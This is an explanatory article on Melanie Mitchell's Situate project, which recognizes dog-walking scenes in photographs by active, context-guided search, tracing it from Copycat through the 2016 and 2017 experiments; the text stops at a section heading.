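# Situate: Melanie Mitchell's project on recognizing visual situations by active search

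## What Situate was meant to do and where the idea came from

Situate is a computer vision program that judges whether a photograph shows a particular kind of situation, such as a person walking a dog. Max Quinn, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues built it at Portland State University under a research grant that ran from 2014 to 2019. The program searches a photograph for the objects the situation normally contains, and each object it finds changes where it looks for the others. Mitchell and her doctoral adviser, Douglas Hofstadter, had developed this style of search decades earlier in Copycat, a program that solves analogy puzzles made of letters.

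Dog-walking was the group's standard example, and it shows why the task is hard. In an ordinary picture of it, a person holds a leash attached to a dog, and both are walking. Quinn, Rhodes and Mitchell (2016), in *Active Object Localization in Visual Situations*, also included less typical pictures, in which the walker rides a bicycle, or has several dogs, or the leash is missing. In one, the walker is another dog. Most people would still call all of these dog-walking. A program that only checked for a person, a dog and a leash would reject several of them, and would wrongly accept a picture of a leashed dog asleep under its owner's café table.

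Quinn and colleagues call a concept of this kind a visual situation. Its images have objects and relations in common more than visual appearance. Other examples are a boxing match, a birthday party and a crowd waiting for a bus. To recognize a situation flexibly, a viewer has to let parts of the concept change. For example, "walking" becomes "riding", "dog" becomes "group of dogs", or "leash" drops out. Hofstadter calls this conceptual slippage, which means replacing one concept with a related one so that a new case can still fit a familiar pattern. Copycat was an attempt to make a computer do this.

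### Copycat and the letter puzzle

Hofstadter devised the letter puzzles and described early versions of Copycat in 1984. A typical puzzle is "If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" Copycat then became Mitchell's dissertation project at the University of Michigan, according to the biography accompanying her 2016 talk, *Using analogy to recognize visual situations*.

Most people answer ijl, because they read the first change as "replace the rightmost letter by its successor" and do the same to ijk. Reading it as "replace the rightmost letter by d" gives ijd, but few people find that satisfying. If the target is iijjkk instead, applying the successor rule literally gives iijjkl, which ignores the obvious likeness between three letters and three pairs of letters. To get iijjll, the solver has to let "letter" slip to "group of letters", just as "dog" can slip to "group of dogs".

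Mitchell and Hofstadter described how Copycat works in *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts*. At the start of a run, the program has only the three strings, the alphabetic category of each letter, and a record of which letters are neighbours and which stand at the ends. It has to build everything else in the Workspace, a shared short-term memory that holds the strings and the structures built on them so far. These structures include relations (k is the successor of j), groups, correspondences between strings, and eventually a rule for the change from abc to abd.

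Small pieces of code called codelets build the structures, each doing one local job. One codelet might test whether k follows j in the alphabet; if it does, another can record the relation in the Workspace. At each stage a codelet either drops the structure or posts a follow-up codelet with an "urgency", a number that reflects how promising the structure looks. All the waiting codelets sit in one pool, and the program picks the next one by a lottery weighted by urgency, with no central routine directing the work.

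The program's long-term knowledge is in a network of concepts, which Hofstadter and Mitchell named the Slipnet. Its nodes are concepts such as "successor", "rightmost" and "letter group", and its links encode how close two concepts are, and so how easily one may slip into the other. When codelets find an instance of a concept, its node becomes active. An active node makes the program more likely to look for more instances and passes some activation to its neighbours, but its activation fades if nothing renews it. The distances between concepts also change during a run. For example, "first" and "last" are linked as opposites, and they become closer when the concept "opposite" is active. The active concepts, which depend on what the program has already found, exert a top-down influence on what it tries next.

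Temperature is a number that measures how disorganized the Workspace is. It starts high, falls as codelets build good structures and rises again if those structures break up. It also sets how random the program's choices are. The program chooses largely at random while there is little structure, because the urgencies rest on weak evidence, and mostly follows the best-rated option once there is a lot of good structure. Simulated annealing, an older optimization technique, also uses a temperature, but lowers it on a fixed schedule. Copycat's temperature depends on how coherent the current interpretation is, so it can rise when a run runs into a problem, allowing the program to reorganize its structures.

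Together these parts produce what Hofstadter called a parallel terraced scan. The program explores many possible readings at once, each at a speed and to a depth that depend on how promising it looks at that moment. Copycat ran on a serial computer, one codelet at a time, so the parallelism came from interleaving. Mitchell and Hofstadter defended the strategy by comparing it to playing a slot machine that has two arms with unknown payoffs. The best policy is to keep trying both arms while shifting plays, at an increasing rate, toward the one that has paid better. This is a mathematical result about slot machines, and extending it to perception is an analogy, though a reasonable one wherever there are far too many paths to try them all.

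### Describing and matching at the same time

Hofstadter and Mitchell avoided a tidier design, in which the program first writes a full description of each string and then looks for the best match between the descriptions. *Conceptual Slippage and Analogy-Making* (1988) includes a run that shows why. The puzzle was what ssrrqqpp changes to if abc changes to abd.

Early in the run, codelets matched the a in abc to the first single s because both are leftmost. Other codelets were binding the doubled letters into groups, and once the group ss existed, a competing match formed between a and the whole group. This match replaced the first because it was supported by four shared or related concepts rather than one, and because those concepts were more abstract. It led to slippages from "letter" to "group" and from "successor" to "predecessor", the second because the groups run backward through the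 alphabet. Copycat translated its rule accordingly and answered ssrrqqoo. On other runs it read the string from right to left, matched a to the group pp, and answered ttrrqqpp. Hofstadter and Mitchell judged both views reasonable and attributed the outcome of the published run to chance.

So the program determined whether ssrrqqpp was eight letters or four groups, and which end was the beginning, while it was comparing the string with abc. If the description had been fixed beforehand, those choices would have been guesses. Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, treats this as the main disagreement with the approach of the Structure-Mapping Engine, the best-known rival program, which receives its two situations as ready-made logical statements and computes the mapping between them. Later versions can revise their descriptions to a limited extent when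 a match scores badly, and the program's developers have published replies to the criticism.

Mitchell also acknowledges Copycat's limitations. She and Hofstadter built the concept network by hand, so the program could adapt concepts it already had but could not learn new ones. They always gave it the two situations to compare, whereas a person would have to recall a relevant one from memory. She calls the architecture and its tuning complicated and "somewhat ad hoc". Copycat's letter strings also came already divided into letters, but a program given a photograph starts with pixels and has to find the dog before it can let "dog" slip to another concept.

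### From letters to photographs

The first attempt to close that gap was a planned system called Petacat, which the US National Science Foundation funded under grant IIS-1018967. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists a budget of $341,269 for September 2010 to August 2014. Mitchell's group proposed to join Copycat to HMAX, a model of object recognition that Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio had based on the visual cortex of mammals. HMAX passes an image through layers that extract increasingly complex textures and shapes, with no feedback from later layers to earlier ones. Copycat was meant to supply that feedback. For example, finding wheels might activate "bicycle", which might activate "rider" and lead the system to look for one. The proposal already included "walking a dog" as a test case.

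The group's closing report on the grant lists three main outcomes: the development and analysis of a brain-inspired network for object recognition, better methods for training that network, and new methods for using context dynamically in computer vision. The report describes the work as "initial steps" and leaves the "complete integrated system" to the group's next project. Petacat produced components and ideas, but in 2014 the group had still not built the combination that gave the project its name.

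The next project was Situate, funded by grant IIS-1423651. Grantome lists the grant at $475,754, running from September 2014 to August 2019. The plan again combined brain-inspired networks for low-level vision with a Copycat-like model of concepts. The project was also meant to produce image collections covering various situations and a public competition in recognizing them. Mitchell led the project. Her project page, *Active situation detection in images*, also lists Quinn, Erik Conser, Anthony Rhodes and Kennedy Hahn. Jordan Witte co-authored the 2017 paper.

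Mitchell continued to present the idea as unfinished. At a workshop on collective intelligence, reported in *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (2021), she suggested that architectures similar to Copycat's might help with visual situations. The Santa Fe Institute's project description *AI Models of Conceptual Abstraction and Analogy-Making* (2023) still called the published Situate a preliminary version and proposed to develop it further.

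### The goal, and the smaller tasks the group took on

The 2016 paper describes most fully what Situate was eventually supposed to do. The program would have a prototype of a situation, such as a human walker holding a leash attached to a dog, with both walking. Given a photograph, it would locate the relevant objects, actions and relationships and map them onto the prototype, with slippages where necessary. It would use the mapping to decide whether the photograph was an instance of the situation, then explain the decision by displaying the mapping with every slippage, such as a cyclist filling the role of the walker or three dogs filling the role of the dog. It would also measure how far the mapping had been "stretched". Quinn and colleagues gave no formula for the stretch, but one could be based on Copycat's concept network, which already assigns a distance to every slippage.

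In most work on recognizing actions or events in images, a program sorts pictures into one of many categories. Quinn and colleagues instead aimed for deep knowledge of one situation. They argued that the possible variations on dog-walking are too open-ended for a program to learn from statistics alone, however large the collection of pictures, and that even when a program sorts pictures correctly, its users may not know what it has understood. They thought an explicit mapping would make this clearer and might also allow a new kind of training, in which a teacher tells the program why an answer was wrong. The 2016 paper reports no experiments testing these expectations.

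The group's published experiments took on smaller tasks. In 2016 the task was to find the walker, the dog and the leash in as few guesses as possible, in photographs known to contain exactly one of each. In 2017 it was to rank photographs by how well they matched dog-walking. Quinn, Conser and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Image Retrieval via Active Grounding of Visual Situations*, recalled that recognizing visual analogies had been one of their original motivations and left it for the longer term. The bicycles, the groups of dogs and the dog-walking dog therefore illustrate the project's aim, and neither program had a mechanism for the slippages they require.

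Situate kept some parts of Copycat. It has a Workspace, and the 2017 version has agents that its builders likened to codelets, with many lines of search interleaved as in the parallel terraced scan. Situate does not include Copycat's temperature. In their unpublished draft *Active Grounding of Visual Situations*, Quinn, Conser and colleagues called such a mechanism essential for regulating this kind of architecture and left it to future work. Neither version included a network of concepts. The user supplied a short list of object categories, and the program learned from labelled photographs how those objects are usually arranged.

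### Boxes, proposals and overlap

Both sets of experiments use bounding boxes, which are rectangles drawn around objects in an image, and object proposals. For each training and test photograph of dog-walking, members of the group drew tight boxes by hand around the walker, the dog and the leash, and these boxes serve as the correct answers. An object proposal is a guess that a particular box contains a particular category of object, such as a dog. Leading detectors of the time tested hundreds or thousands of proposals per image, which is why Quinn and colleagues cared about how many a search needs.

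The usual score for a guess is its intersection over union, or IOU. It is the area that the proposed box and the correct box have in common, divided by the area that they cover together:

IOU = area of overlap ÷ area of union

The IOU is 1 when a proposed box matches the correct box exactly and 0 when the two don't overlap. Suppose the correct box around a dog is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, so it covers 10,000 pixels, and the proposed box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the IOU is 8,000 ÷ 12,000, or about 0.67. If the proposed box is 50 pixels too far to the right, the overlap falls to 5,000 pixels, the union grows to 15,000, and the IOU is about 0.33.

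By convention, an IOU of at least 0.5 counts as finding the object, so the first guess succeeds and the second fails, even though the second covers half the dog's box. This threshold is hardest to meet for thin or small objects (a leash is often both), because an error of a few pixels can remove most of the overlap.

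## The 2016 experiments: using one object to find the next

Quinn and colleagues designed the first published version of Situate expecting each object the program found to make the others easier to locate. A program that used the objects it had already found to direct its search should then need far fewer proposals than one that ignored them. The 2016 experiments measured this difference.

### The photographs and the task

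Quinn and colleagues knew of no public collection that showed one situation in great variety, so members of the group photographed people walking dogs in different places. Their collection, the Portland State Dog-Walking Images, had 700 photographs in 2016. An older collection, Stanford 40 Actions, had fewer and less varied dog-walking pictures, which did not have boxes around all three objects. The group at first offered its photographs for download, but now asks researchers on its project page, *Active situation detection in images*, to request them by email.

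The experiments used the 500 photographs that show exactly one human walker, one dog and one leash. These still contain clutter, such as buildings and passers-by. The program could assume that all three were present, so it never had to decide whether a photograph showed dog-walking. A run succeeded if the program found the walker, dog and leash within 1,000 proposals, at the usual IOU threshold of 0.5. The main measure was the median number of proposals per photograph. Quinn and colleagues preferred the median to the mean because it can include failed runs, which have no finishing time to average.

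### What the program learned before a search

The program learned the usual size (box area divided by image area) and shape (box width divided by box height) of each kind of object from the boxes in the training photographs. Walkers tend to have larger and narrower boxes than dogs, and leash boxes vary much more than either. The program modelled each quantity with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. This suited the data because a log-normal distribution never produces a negative size and gives more weight to small values. These distributions are priors, which describe what to expect before the program has found anything.

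The program had no learned prior for location and treated every point in the image as equally likely. Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle of the frame, and Quinn and colleagues did not want the program to model that habit.

The situation model describes how the three objects relate to one another. Its core is a set of joint Gaussian distributions, which are bell curves over several quantities at once. Each box centre has a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, so the location distribution for all three objects covers six numbers. The program also learned a location distribution for each pair of objects, and a matching set of distributions for size and shape. Because the model treats location and size separately, the program looks for the dog in the same area whether the walker is large and close to the camera or small and far away, although the distance between dog and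 walker in the picture should be quite different.

Quinn and colleagues chose Gaussians because they can be learned quickly and updated quickly during a search. They acknowledged that the fit was sometimes poor. A Gaussian has a single peak, so if dogs appear about equally often to the left and right of their walkers, the peak falls on the walker.

### How a find changes the search

Conditioning a distribution on a find means recalculating it in the light of the found object's position. StatProofBook, an online collection of statistical proofs, gives the general formula for Gaussians. If x₁ stands for the unknown coordinates (say, the dog's) and x₂ for the known ones (the walker's), the new mean and the new covariance are:

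μ₁|₂ = μ₁ + Σ₁₂ Σ₂₂⁻¹ (x₂ − μ₂)

Σ₁|₂ = Σ₁₁ − Σ₁₂ Σ₂₂⁻¹ Σ₂₁

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average positions of the dog and the walker in the training photographs. Σ₁₁ and Σ₂₂ describe how much each position varies, while Σ₁₂ and its transpose Σ₂₁ describe how the two vary together. The top line shifts the dog's expected position according to how far the walker is from the walker's average position. The bottom line reduces the uncertainty about the dog's position, and reduces it more when the two positions are closely related.

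With one coordinate for each object, the formula becomes simpler. Lancaster University's *Conditional Distributions* gives a version that uses the correlation ρ and the standard deviations σ:

expected dog position = μ(dog) + ρ × (σ(dog) ÷ σ(walker)) × (walker position − μ(walker))

standard deviation = σ(dog) × √(1 − ρ²)

Here is an example with invented numbers. Positions run from −0.5 at the left edge of the image to 0.5 at the right edge. Walker and dog positions each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The program finds a walker at 0.3. Then:

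expected dog position = 0 + 0.8 × (0.2 ÷ 0.2) × (0.3 − 0) = 0.24

standard deviation = 0.2 × √(1 − 0.64) = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

About 95% of a bell curve lies within two standard deviations of its mean, so nearly all the program's guesses for the dog's horizontal position now fall between 0 and 0.48, rather than anywhere across the image. Finding one object has cut the width of the search by about half. In the real program, the dog's vertical position, size and shape also become more predictable.

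Finding an object's approximate location is still useful. Suppose the program's box is slightly off and puts the walker at 0.35. By the same arithmetic, the expected dog position moves from 0.24 to 0.28, a small error compared with a standard deviation of 0.12.

It also shows that the uniform prior only partly excludes the photographers' habits. The expected dog position of 0.24 is closer to the centre than the walker's 0.3, because the formula moves the estimate toward the average position in the training photographs. If the photographers tended to put their subjects in the middle, that habit affects the search as soon as the program finds its first object.

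### The search loop

At each step the program picks at random one of the objects it has not yet located. It draws a position, a size and a shape from that object's current distributions to make a box, called an object proposal. If the box runs over the edge of the photograph, the program crops it. The program then scores the proposal between 0 and 1. In these experiments the score was the proposal's actual IOU with the correct box.

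If a proposal scores 0.5 or more, the program adds it to the Workspace as a final detection and stops looking for that object. If it scores from 0.25 up to 0.5, the program adds it as a provisional detection, unless the Workspace already has a better provisional box for the same object. Either way, the program keeps looking for a better one. It discards proposals that score below 0.25. Whenever the Workspace changes, the program updates each object's distributions, conditioning them only on the boxes there for the other two objects, so a poor box for the walker does not restrict the search for a better one.

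In a sample run that Quinn and colleagues describe, the first five proposals scored too low to keep. The sixth was a box for the walker with a score of 0.36, and the program used it to narrow the search for the dog and the leash. By the 19th proposal it had found the dog, with an IOU of 0.55. The dog's position then helped the program replace its rough box for the walker, and after 26 proposals it had final boxes for all three objects.

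### Results

The group tested the program with ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the 500 photographs into ten sets of 50, and in each of ten rounds the program trained on 450 photographs and searched the other 50. This tested the program on every photograph, but never on one it had trained on in that round. The reported figures combine all ten rounds.

The experiments compared seven methods, three of which used the situation model. Of the other four, the simplest drew positions, sizes and shapes from fixed, broad ranges. Another used the learned sizes and shapes but never updated them. A third drew positions from a salience map, which marks the parts of an image that stand out in brightness, colour or edges. The fourth was Randomized Prim's, a published algorithm that makes boxes by joining neighbouring patches of similar appearance.

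On most of the photographs, all four failed to find the three objects within 1,000 proposals. Randomized Prim's failed even though its scoring was more lenient. Its boxes counted if they matched any of the three objects, while Situate had to pick a category first and then match the object in that category.

The best version of Situate combined the situation model with learned sizes and shapes and a salience map. It needed a median of fewer than 200 proposals. Without the salience map it did only slightly worse, so nearly all of the benefit came from the situation model. The cleanest comparison in the study is between Situate without the salience map and one of the failed methods, because they differ only in that Situate updates its expectations after finding an object.

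Provisional detections made the search much faster. When Quinn and colleagues let only final detections guide the best version's search, the median nearly quadrupled. Final detections were still useful guidance by themselves, since the program succeeded on most photographs, which none of the methods without a situation model did.

The group also counted the proposals between one final detection and the next. With the situation model, the first object took the most proposals and the other two took far fewer, as the theory predicts. Without it, each later object took more proposals than the first, since the program had already found the easy objects and had nothing to help it find the hard ones. In the two fastest versions, the third object unexpectedly took more proposals than the second. Quinn and colleagues attributed this to the leash, which the program usually found after the walker and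 the dog.

Leashes also account for most of the failures. The best version failed to complete the search on about 75 of the 500 photographs, or 15%. In many of these, it found a box covering part of the leash but could not improve it enough to reach an IOU of 0.5. Many leashes are small, and others have sizes or shapes far from the learned average, so the program seldom proposed the right box even when it was searching in the right place. Quinn and colleagues suggested that, to do better, a program would have to recognize small interactions, such as a hand holding a leash.

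### The oracle

The study's main limitation is its scoring. In 2016 Situate could not recognize a dog, so an "oracle", a routine with access to the correct boxes, calculated the true IOU of every proposal. The optional salience map was the only part of the program that used the image's pixels.

Quinn and colleagues chose this arrangement to measure how much situation knowledge and context speed up a search, not to judge any particular object classifier. This is a reasonable way to isolate one part of a system, because with a trained classifier it would have been hard to tell whether a slow run came from poor guidance or from poor scores.

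But the oracle also removed much of what makes real photographs difficult. A classifier might give a high score to a passer-by who has no dog, and the program would then look for the dog beside the wrong person. The oracle compared every box with the true walker, so a passer-by elsewhere in the picture scored zero. Every box that entered the Workspace was at least partly right, so the search could not be misdirected by a wrong one. For the same reason, the median of under 200 proposals is weak evidence of how Situate would compare with the detectors of the time, which had to judge every proposal from the image.

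Of the findings, the one about provisional detections depends most on the oracle. It requires a scorer that can tell a box with an IOU of 0.3 from one with an IOU of 0.1, which is harder than saying whether a box contains a dog. Quinn and colleagues acknowledged that their results support the hypothesis only if the program receives feedback about partial detections. The 2016 experiments therefore provide strong evidence about the value of guidance, but only when recognition is perfect. For the 2017 version, Quinn and colleagues trained models to estimate the overlap from the image.

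### Two refinements

The group then tried to improve individual parts of the search. In *Fast On-Line Kernel Density Estimation for Active Object Localization*, Rhodes, Quinn and Mitchell (2016) replaced the Gaussians for box size with kernel density estimation. This method puts a small bump at each training example and adds the bumps together, so the curve can have several peaks or a lopsided shape. Once the program has found a walker, it predicts the dog's size by giving more weight to training photographs with walkers of similar width and height.

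After each find, the program also grouped the training photographs by the relative size of the objects found so far and, when it had found more than one, by the distance between them. It then based its estimates on only the group most similar to the photograph it was searching. A mathematical shortcut made the estimates fast enough to recalculate during a run.

This version's median was 24% lower than that of the version with Gaussians, and it based its size estimates on an average of about 25 photographs, while the other methods used all 450. The program still needed all 450 labelled photographs to select the 25 from, so the saving is smaller than it sounds. The selection seems to have been important. When Rhodes and colleagues used the flexible curves without it, the program found all three objects in only 58.6% of the photographs, compared with roughly 85% for the best version in the earlier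 experiments, which used a salience map. The location model was still Gaussian, and the oracle still did the scoring.

*Gaussian Processes with Context-Supported Priors for Active Object Localization* (Rhodes, Witte and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to turn a rough box into a good one without the oracle. The researchers trained a model to estimate, from the image inside a box, how far the box was from the centre of the walker. The search started with ten boxes drawn from the situation model. A Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating a whole surface from a few measured points, used these boxes' scores to map where the walker was likely to be and how uncertain each estimate was. The program then tested five more positions that looked promising or were still uncertain and updated the map, repeating the process until it had made 50 proposals in total.

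In 440 trials on 60 test photographs, this method located the walker 75.7% of the time. Box regression, a standard technique that corrects a rough box in a single step, succeeded in 48.2% of trials when trained on boxes already close to the walker and in 44.1% when trained on a wider range of boxes. The version trained on close boxes improved its starting box slightly more often than the Gaussian process did (94% of trials against 87%), but usually by much less. The median gain in IOU was about 0.11 for box regression and 0.49 for the Gaussian process.

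The comparison was uneven, though. Box regression examined one box once, while the Gaussian process could test 50. Rhodes and colleagues also gave their program the true positions of the dog and the leash. In the earlier experiments the program usually found the walker first and the leash last, so here it was given the position of the hardest object to find and used it to find the easiest. Rhodes and colleagues defended using the true positions by citing the 2016 result that imperfect context still helps, but in that experiment the oracle had checked every imperfect box.

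## The 2017 system: competing agents that rank photographs

For the next version of Situate, Quinn and colleagues removed the oracle, so the program had to judge its own guesses from the pixels. They also gave it the harder task of scoring a set of photographs, only some of which showed dog-walking, so that a person searching a large collection would see the best matches first. Their paper came out in 2017 and appeared the following year in the proceedings of an IEEE conference on semantic computing.

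### Judging a box without the oracle

When the program proposes a box, it passes that part of the photograph through VGG-f, a neural network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The network reduces the patch to 4,096 numbers, called features, which describe its visual content. A separate formula for each category of object turns the features into a predicted IOU:

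predicted IOU = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆f₄₀₉₆

Here f₁ to f₄₀₉₆ are the features, w₁ to w₄₀₉₆ are their weights and b is a constant. The group fitted the weights by ridge regression, which minimizes the error on the training patches plus a penalty for large weights. Without the penalty, a formula with 4,096 weights could easily fit accidental details of the 400 training photographs.

The predicted IOU is the proposal's internal support, and it can be wrong. In an unpublished draft, Quinn and colleagues show a box for which the dog formula predicts an overlap of 0.4, which is too high. In another example, the leash formula correctly predicts zero for a box that covers the walker.

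External support measures how well a proposal fits the detections already in the Workspace, according to the situation model. A box around a person gets more external support if the program has found a dog where that person's dog would normally be. The program combines internal and external support into total support, its overall rating of the proposal. Quinn and colleagues left the exact formulas for external and total support to an online supplement, so the paper does not show how much weight context had relative to appearance.

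The situation model also changed. The 2016 model handled location separately from size and shape, while the 2017 model is a single Gaussian over twelve numbers: two centre coordinates, a size and a shape for each of the three objects. The walker's size can therefore shift the dog's expected position, for instance further below the walker's centre when the walker is close to the camera and looks larger. The walker's size cannot widen the search area, because the remaining uncertainty in a Gaussian does not depend on the values the program has observed.

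### Three kinds of agent

Agents, small procedures modelled on Copycat's codelets, search the photograph. An explorer agent picks one of the three categories and draws a box from that category's current distributions, much as the 2016 program did at every step. A refiner agent tries to improve an existing proposal, using a second set of formulas that take the same 4,096 features and predict how the box should move or change size. Quinn and colleagues found this refinement crucial for locating objects.

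Each RCNN-prior agent suggests one box from Faster-RCNN, a 2015 neural network that proposes boxes and scores them for known categories. The group retrained an open-source copy on the dog-walking photographs and ran it on each test photograph before the search began.

At the start of a run, the pool holds 30 explorers and ten RCNN-priors for each of the three categories, making 60 agents in total. The program picks an agent at random, runs it and deletes it. The box that Faster-RCNN ranks first for the dog is therefore no more likely to be tried early than the one it ranks tenth. The program replaces each explorer it uses with a new one, but does not replace the RCNN-priors. As the Faster-RCNN boxes run out, the search depends more on explorers, which draw from distributions shaped by the current detections.

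If a proposal's internal support passes one threshold, the program adds a refiner for it to the pool. If its total support passes a second threshold, the proposal becomes a detection. A rival proposal with higher total support can replace a detection at any time during the run. A run lasts at most 300 steps, and one agent runs at each step.

### A run that corrects its own mistake

The paper describes one run on a photograph with more than one person and a small, hard-to-see leash. At step 1 an explorer proposes a box for the walker, but the box has very low internal support and the program discards it. At step 3 an RCNN-prior agent proposes the box that Faster-RCNN rated most likely to be the walker. This box has high internal support and the program accepts it, but it contains the wrong person. The program now treats places near that person as the likely locations of the dog and the leash.

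At step 5 another RCNN-prior agent finds the dog. The positions of the dog and the walker relative to each other fit the situation model poorly, so the two detections support each other only weakly. An explorer proposes a leash at step 14, and a refiner improves the box enough at step 16 for the program to accept it. This leash is a mistake too. Quinn and colleagues note that false leashes are very common, both for Situate and for Faster-RCNN, because many line-like things in a photograph resemble a leash.

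At this point the wrong walker and the false leash support each other strongly, and the dog, the only correct detection, is the worst fit. An explorer then proposes a different person. This box has high internal support and also gets external support from the dog, so it replaces the first walker, whose total support is lower. The false leash loses most of its external support, and a better leash detection soon replaces it. All three detections now fit together, and the run ends.

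The program could recover from the mistake because it had never treated the first walker detection as final. The dog detection also had enough support from its own appearance to stay in the Workspace while it was inconsistent with the other two detections. If the program had required every new detection to be consistent with the walker, it might have rejected the dog.

According to the paper's summary of the algorithm, the program stops as soon as it has detected all three objects. But by that rule this run would have ended at step 16, with the wrong person and the wrong leash. The program must have used a stricter condition, perhaps a minimum level of support for each detection.

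### From detections to a score

At the end of a run, the program combines the total supports of its detections into a situation match score. If the supports are s₁ to sₙ, the score is their geometric mean, with 0.01 added to each:

match score = [(s₁ + 0.01) × (s₂ + 0.01) × … × (sₙ + 0.01)]^(1/n)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the walker has a total support of 0.8, the dog 0.7 and the leash 0.2. Then:

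match score = (0.81 × 0.71 × 0.21)^(1/3) = 0.1208^(1/3) ≈ 0.49

An ordinary average of the three supports would be 0.57. The geometric mean is lower because a low support reduces it more, which suits a task where all the parts should be present. The added 0.01 keeps a support of zero from making the product zero. With a leash support of 0, the example would still score about 0.18.

The two descriptions of the program treat a missing object differently. In the published paper, a photograph gets the minimum score of 0.01 if the program fails to detect any one of the objects. In the draft, Quinn and colleagues apply the minimum only when the program detects nothing, and otherwise take the mean over whatever it has found. Taken literally, the draft's rule has the odd effect that finding another object can lower the score. A walker at 0.8 and a dog at 0.7 with no leash would score about 0.75,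 but adding a leash at 0.2 would lower the score to 0.48.

The published rule avoids this, but under it a photograph of someone walking a dog without a leash should score no better than one of an empty street, even though the group had used the missing leash as an example of a variation that people accept easily.

### The retrieval test

Quinn and colleagues trained the program on 400 of their 500 dog-walking photographs and kept the other 100 for testing. They added 400 negative photographs from Visual Genome, a public collection with labelled objects. Some showed people and dogs doing something other than dog-walking, while others showed people without dogs, dogs without people, or neither.

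The measure was single-image recall at N, the share of positive photographs that rank in the top N when each is ranked alone against all 400 negatives. For N = 1, a positive counts only if it ranks above every negative. A random ordering would put about a quarter of the positives in the top 100.

The test included three other methods. The first, Uniform, was a version of Situate whose explorers chose box locations evenly across the whole image, and box sizes and shapes evenly from fixed ranges. The second took Faster-RCNN's highest-scoring box for each object and combined the three scores with the same kind of geometric mean. The third was IRSG ("Image Retrieval using Scene Graphs"), a 2015 system that matches a graph of objects and relations to an image. The group gave IRSG the 300 best Faster-RCNN boxes for each category and trained it on the spatial relation between each pair of objects.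 IRSG scores every box for appearance and every pair of boxes for how well it fits the relation, then looks for the best overall combination.

Situate and Uniform involve chance, so the group ran each of them ten times and averaged the results:

| Share of positives in the top N, for N = | Situate | Uniform | Faster-RCNN | IRSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
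| 5 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Situate did best at every N. Its advantage over Faster-RCNN was largest near the top of the ranking, with twice as many positives in the top five, and had almost disappeared by the top 100. Faster-RCNN could separate most dog-walking photographs from most of the others, but it often ranked a few negatives above them.

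The figures for N = 1 are the least stable, because each depends on the single highest-scoring negative. Situate's recall rises from 0.37 to 0.50 when one negative may rank higher (N = 2), so in an average run a single negative kept 13 of the 100 positives out of first place. The standard deviations at N = 1 were 0.09 for Situate and 0.07 for Uniform, about as large as the gap in recall between the two. These deviations reflect only the randomness of the search, since every run used the same photographs. Situate's lead of 8 to 18 points over Uniform at all six values of N is better evidence than the result for N = 1 alone.

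IRSG did no better than Faster-RCNN, although it had many more boxes to choose from and modeled how the objects relate. Its relationship models seem to have added almost nothing. *Revisiting Visual Grounding* (Conser, Watson and colleagues, 2019) later found the same weakness on IRSG's own test photographs.

### Why Situate ranked photographs better

Quinn and colleagues looked at the final boxes to see where the methods differed. Situate was better at picking the right person as the walker and at finding leashes, small dogs and partly hidden objects. Faster-RCNN sometimes found a faint leash too, but gave it a low score, which lowered the score of the whole photograph. Situate could score the same leash higher because the leash lay between a walker and a dog. External support also helped with the negatives. All the methods made confident false detections, but in Situate these seldom fitted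 together, so they were less likely to produce a high match score. The paper gives no counts for these observations.

The situation model could therefore have helped by directing the explorers to better places, by improving the scores of boxes once the program had found them, or both. The experiment does not separate these effects. Quinn and colleagues say in one place that Uniform differs from Situate only in how its explorers draw boxes, and in another that it lacks the relationship model altogether. If the first description is right, Uniform still used external support, and the gap between the programs measures the value of guidance, including the learned sizes and shapes. If the second is right, the gap measures the combined effect of guidance and scoring. Testing one version with unguided explorers and another without external support would have separated the two effects.

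### The earlier version and the search that went wrong

The unpublished draft describes a simpler program whose only agents were refiners and "proposers", which worked like the later explorers. It had no RCNN-prior agents, and a run could last 1,000 steps. The draft reports typical single runs rather than averages. On the Portland photographs, Quinn and colleagues recorded a recall for Situate of 0.27 at N = 1, 0.57 at N = 10 and 0.89 at N = 100. Uniform's recall was 0, 0.30 and 0.74 at the same values of N.

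Both programs did better in the later version, but Uniform improved much more, and Situate's lead at N = 10 fell from 27 points to 11. The most obvious reason is that the RCNN-prior agents gave both programs good boxes from the start, so guidance could add less. But the group also changed other things between the two versions and did not test the effect of adding these agents separately.

The draft also includes a test on photographs from Stanford 40 Actions, which researchers at Stanford had collected through online image searches. The group selected 145 dog-walking pictures with exactly one dog and one leash. Situate still used models trained only on the Portland photographs, and it did about as well on the new ones. It placed 60% of them in the top ten, compared with 37% for Faster-RCNN and 20% for IRSG. So what Situate had learned about dog-walking was not specific to the group's own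 pictures.

Situate scored lower than other methods in some of the draft's comparisons. On the Stanford photographs, Faster-RCNN put 0.28 of the positives first, against 0.21 for Situate. On the Portland photographs, IRSG put 0.94 of the positives in the top 100 and Faster-RCNN put 0.91, against 0.89 for Situate.

One failure shows how guidance can do harm. Situate accepted the wrong person as the walker and looked for the dog and the leash around that person. It found neither and gave the photograph a low score. Faster-RCNN picked the same wrong person, but it looked for each object independently, so it found both and gave the photograph a high score. The oracle in the 2016 experiments had ruled out this kind of error.

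The program could go wrong in this way even though each proposer had a 50% chance of ignoring the current location distribution and drawing a position from the whole image. Evidently this was not always enough to find a small object within 1,000 steps. The RCNN-prior agents in the published version give the program a better way to recover, because Faster-RCNN computes their boxes before the search begins and a wrong detection cannot move those boxes. In the published sample run, one of these agents found the dog two steps after the program accepted the wrong walker.

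### How much of Copycat was in the program

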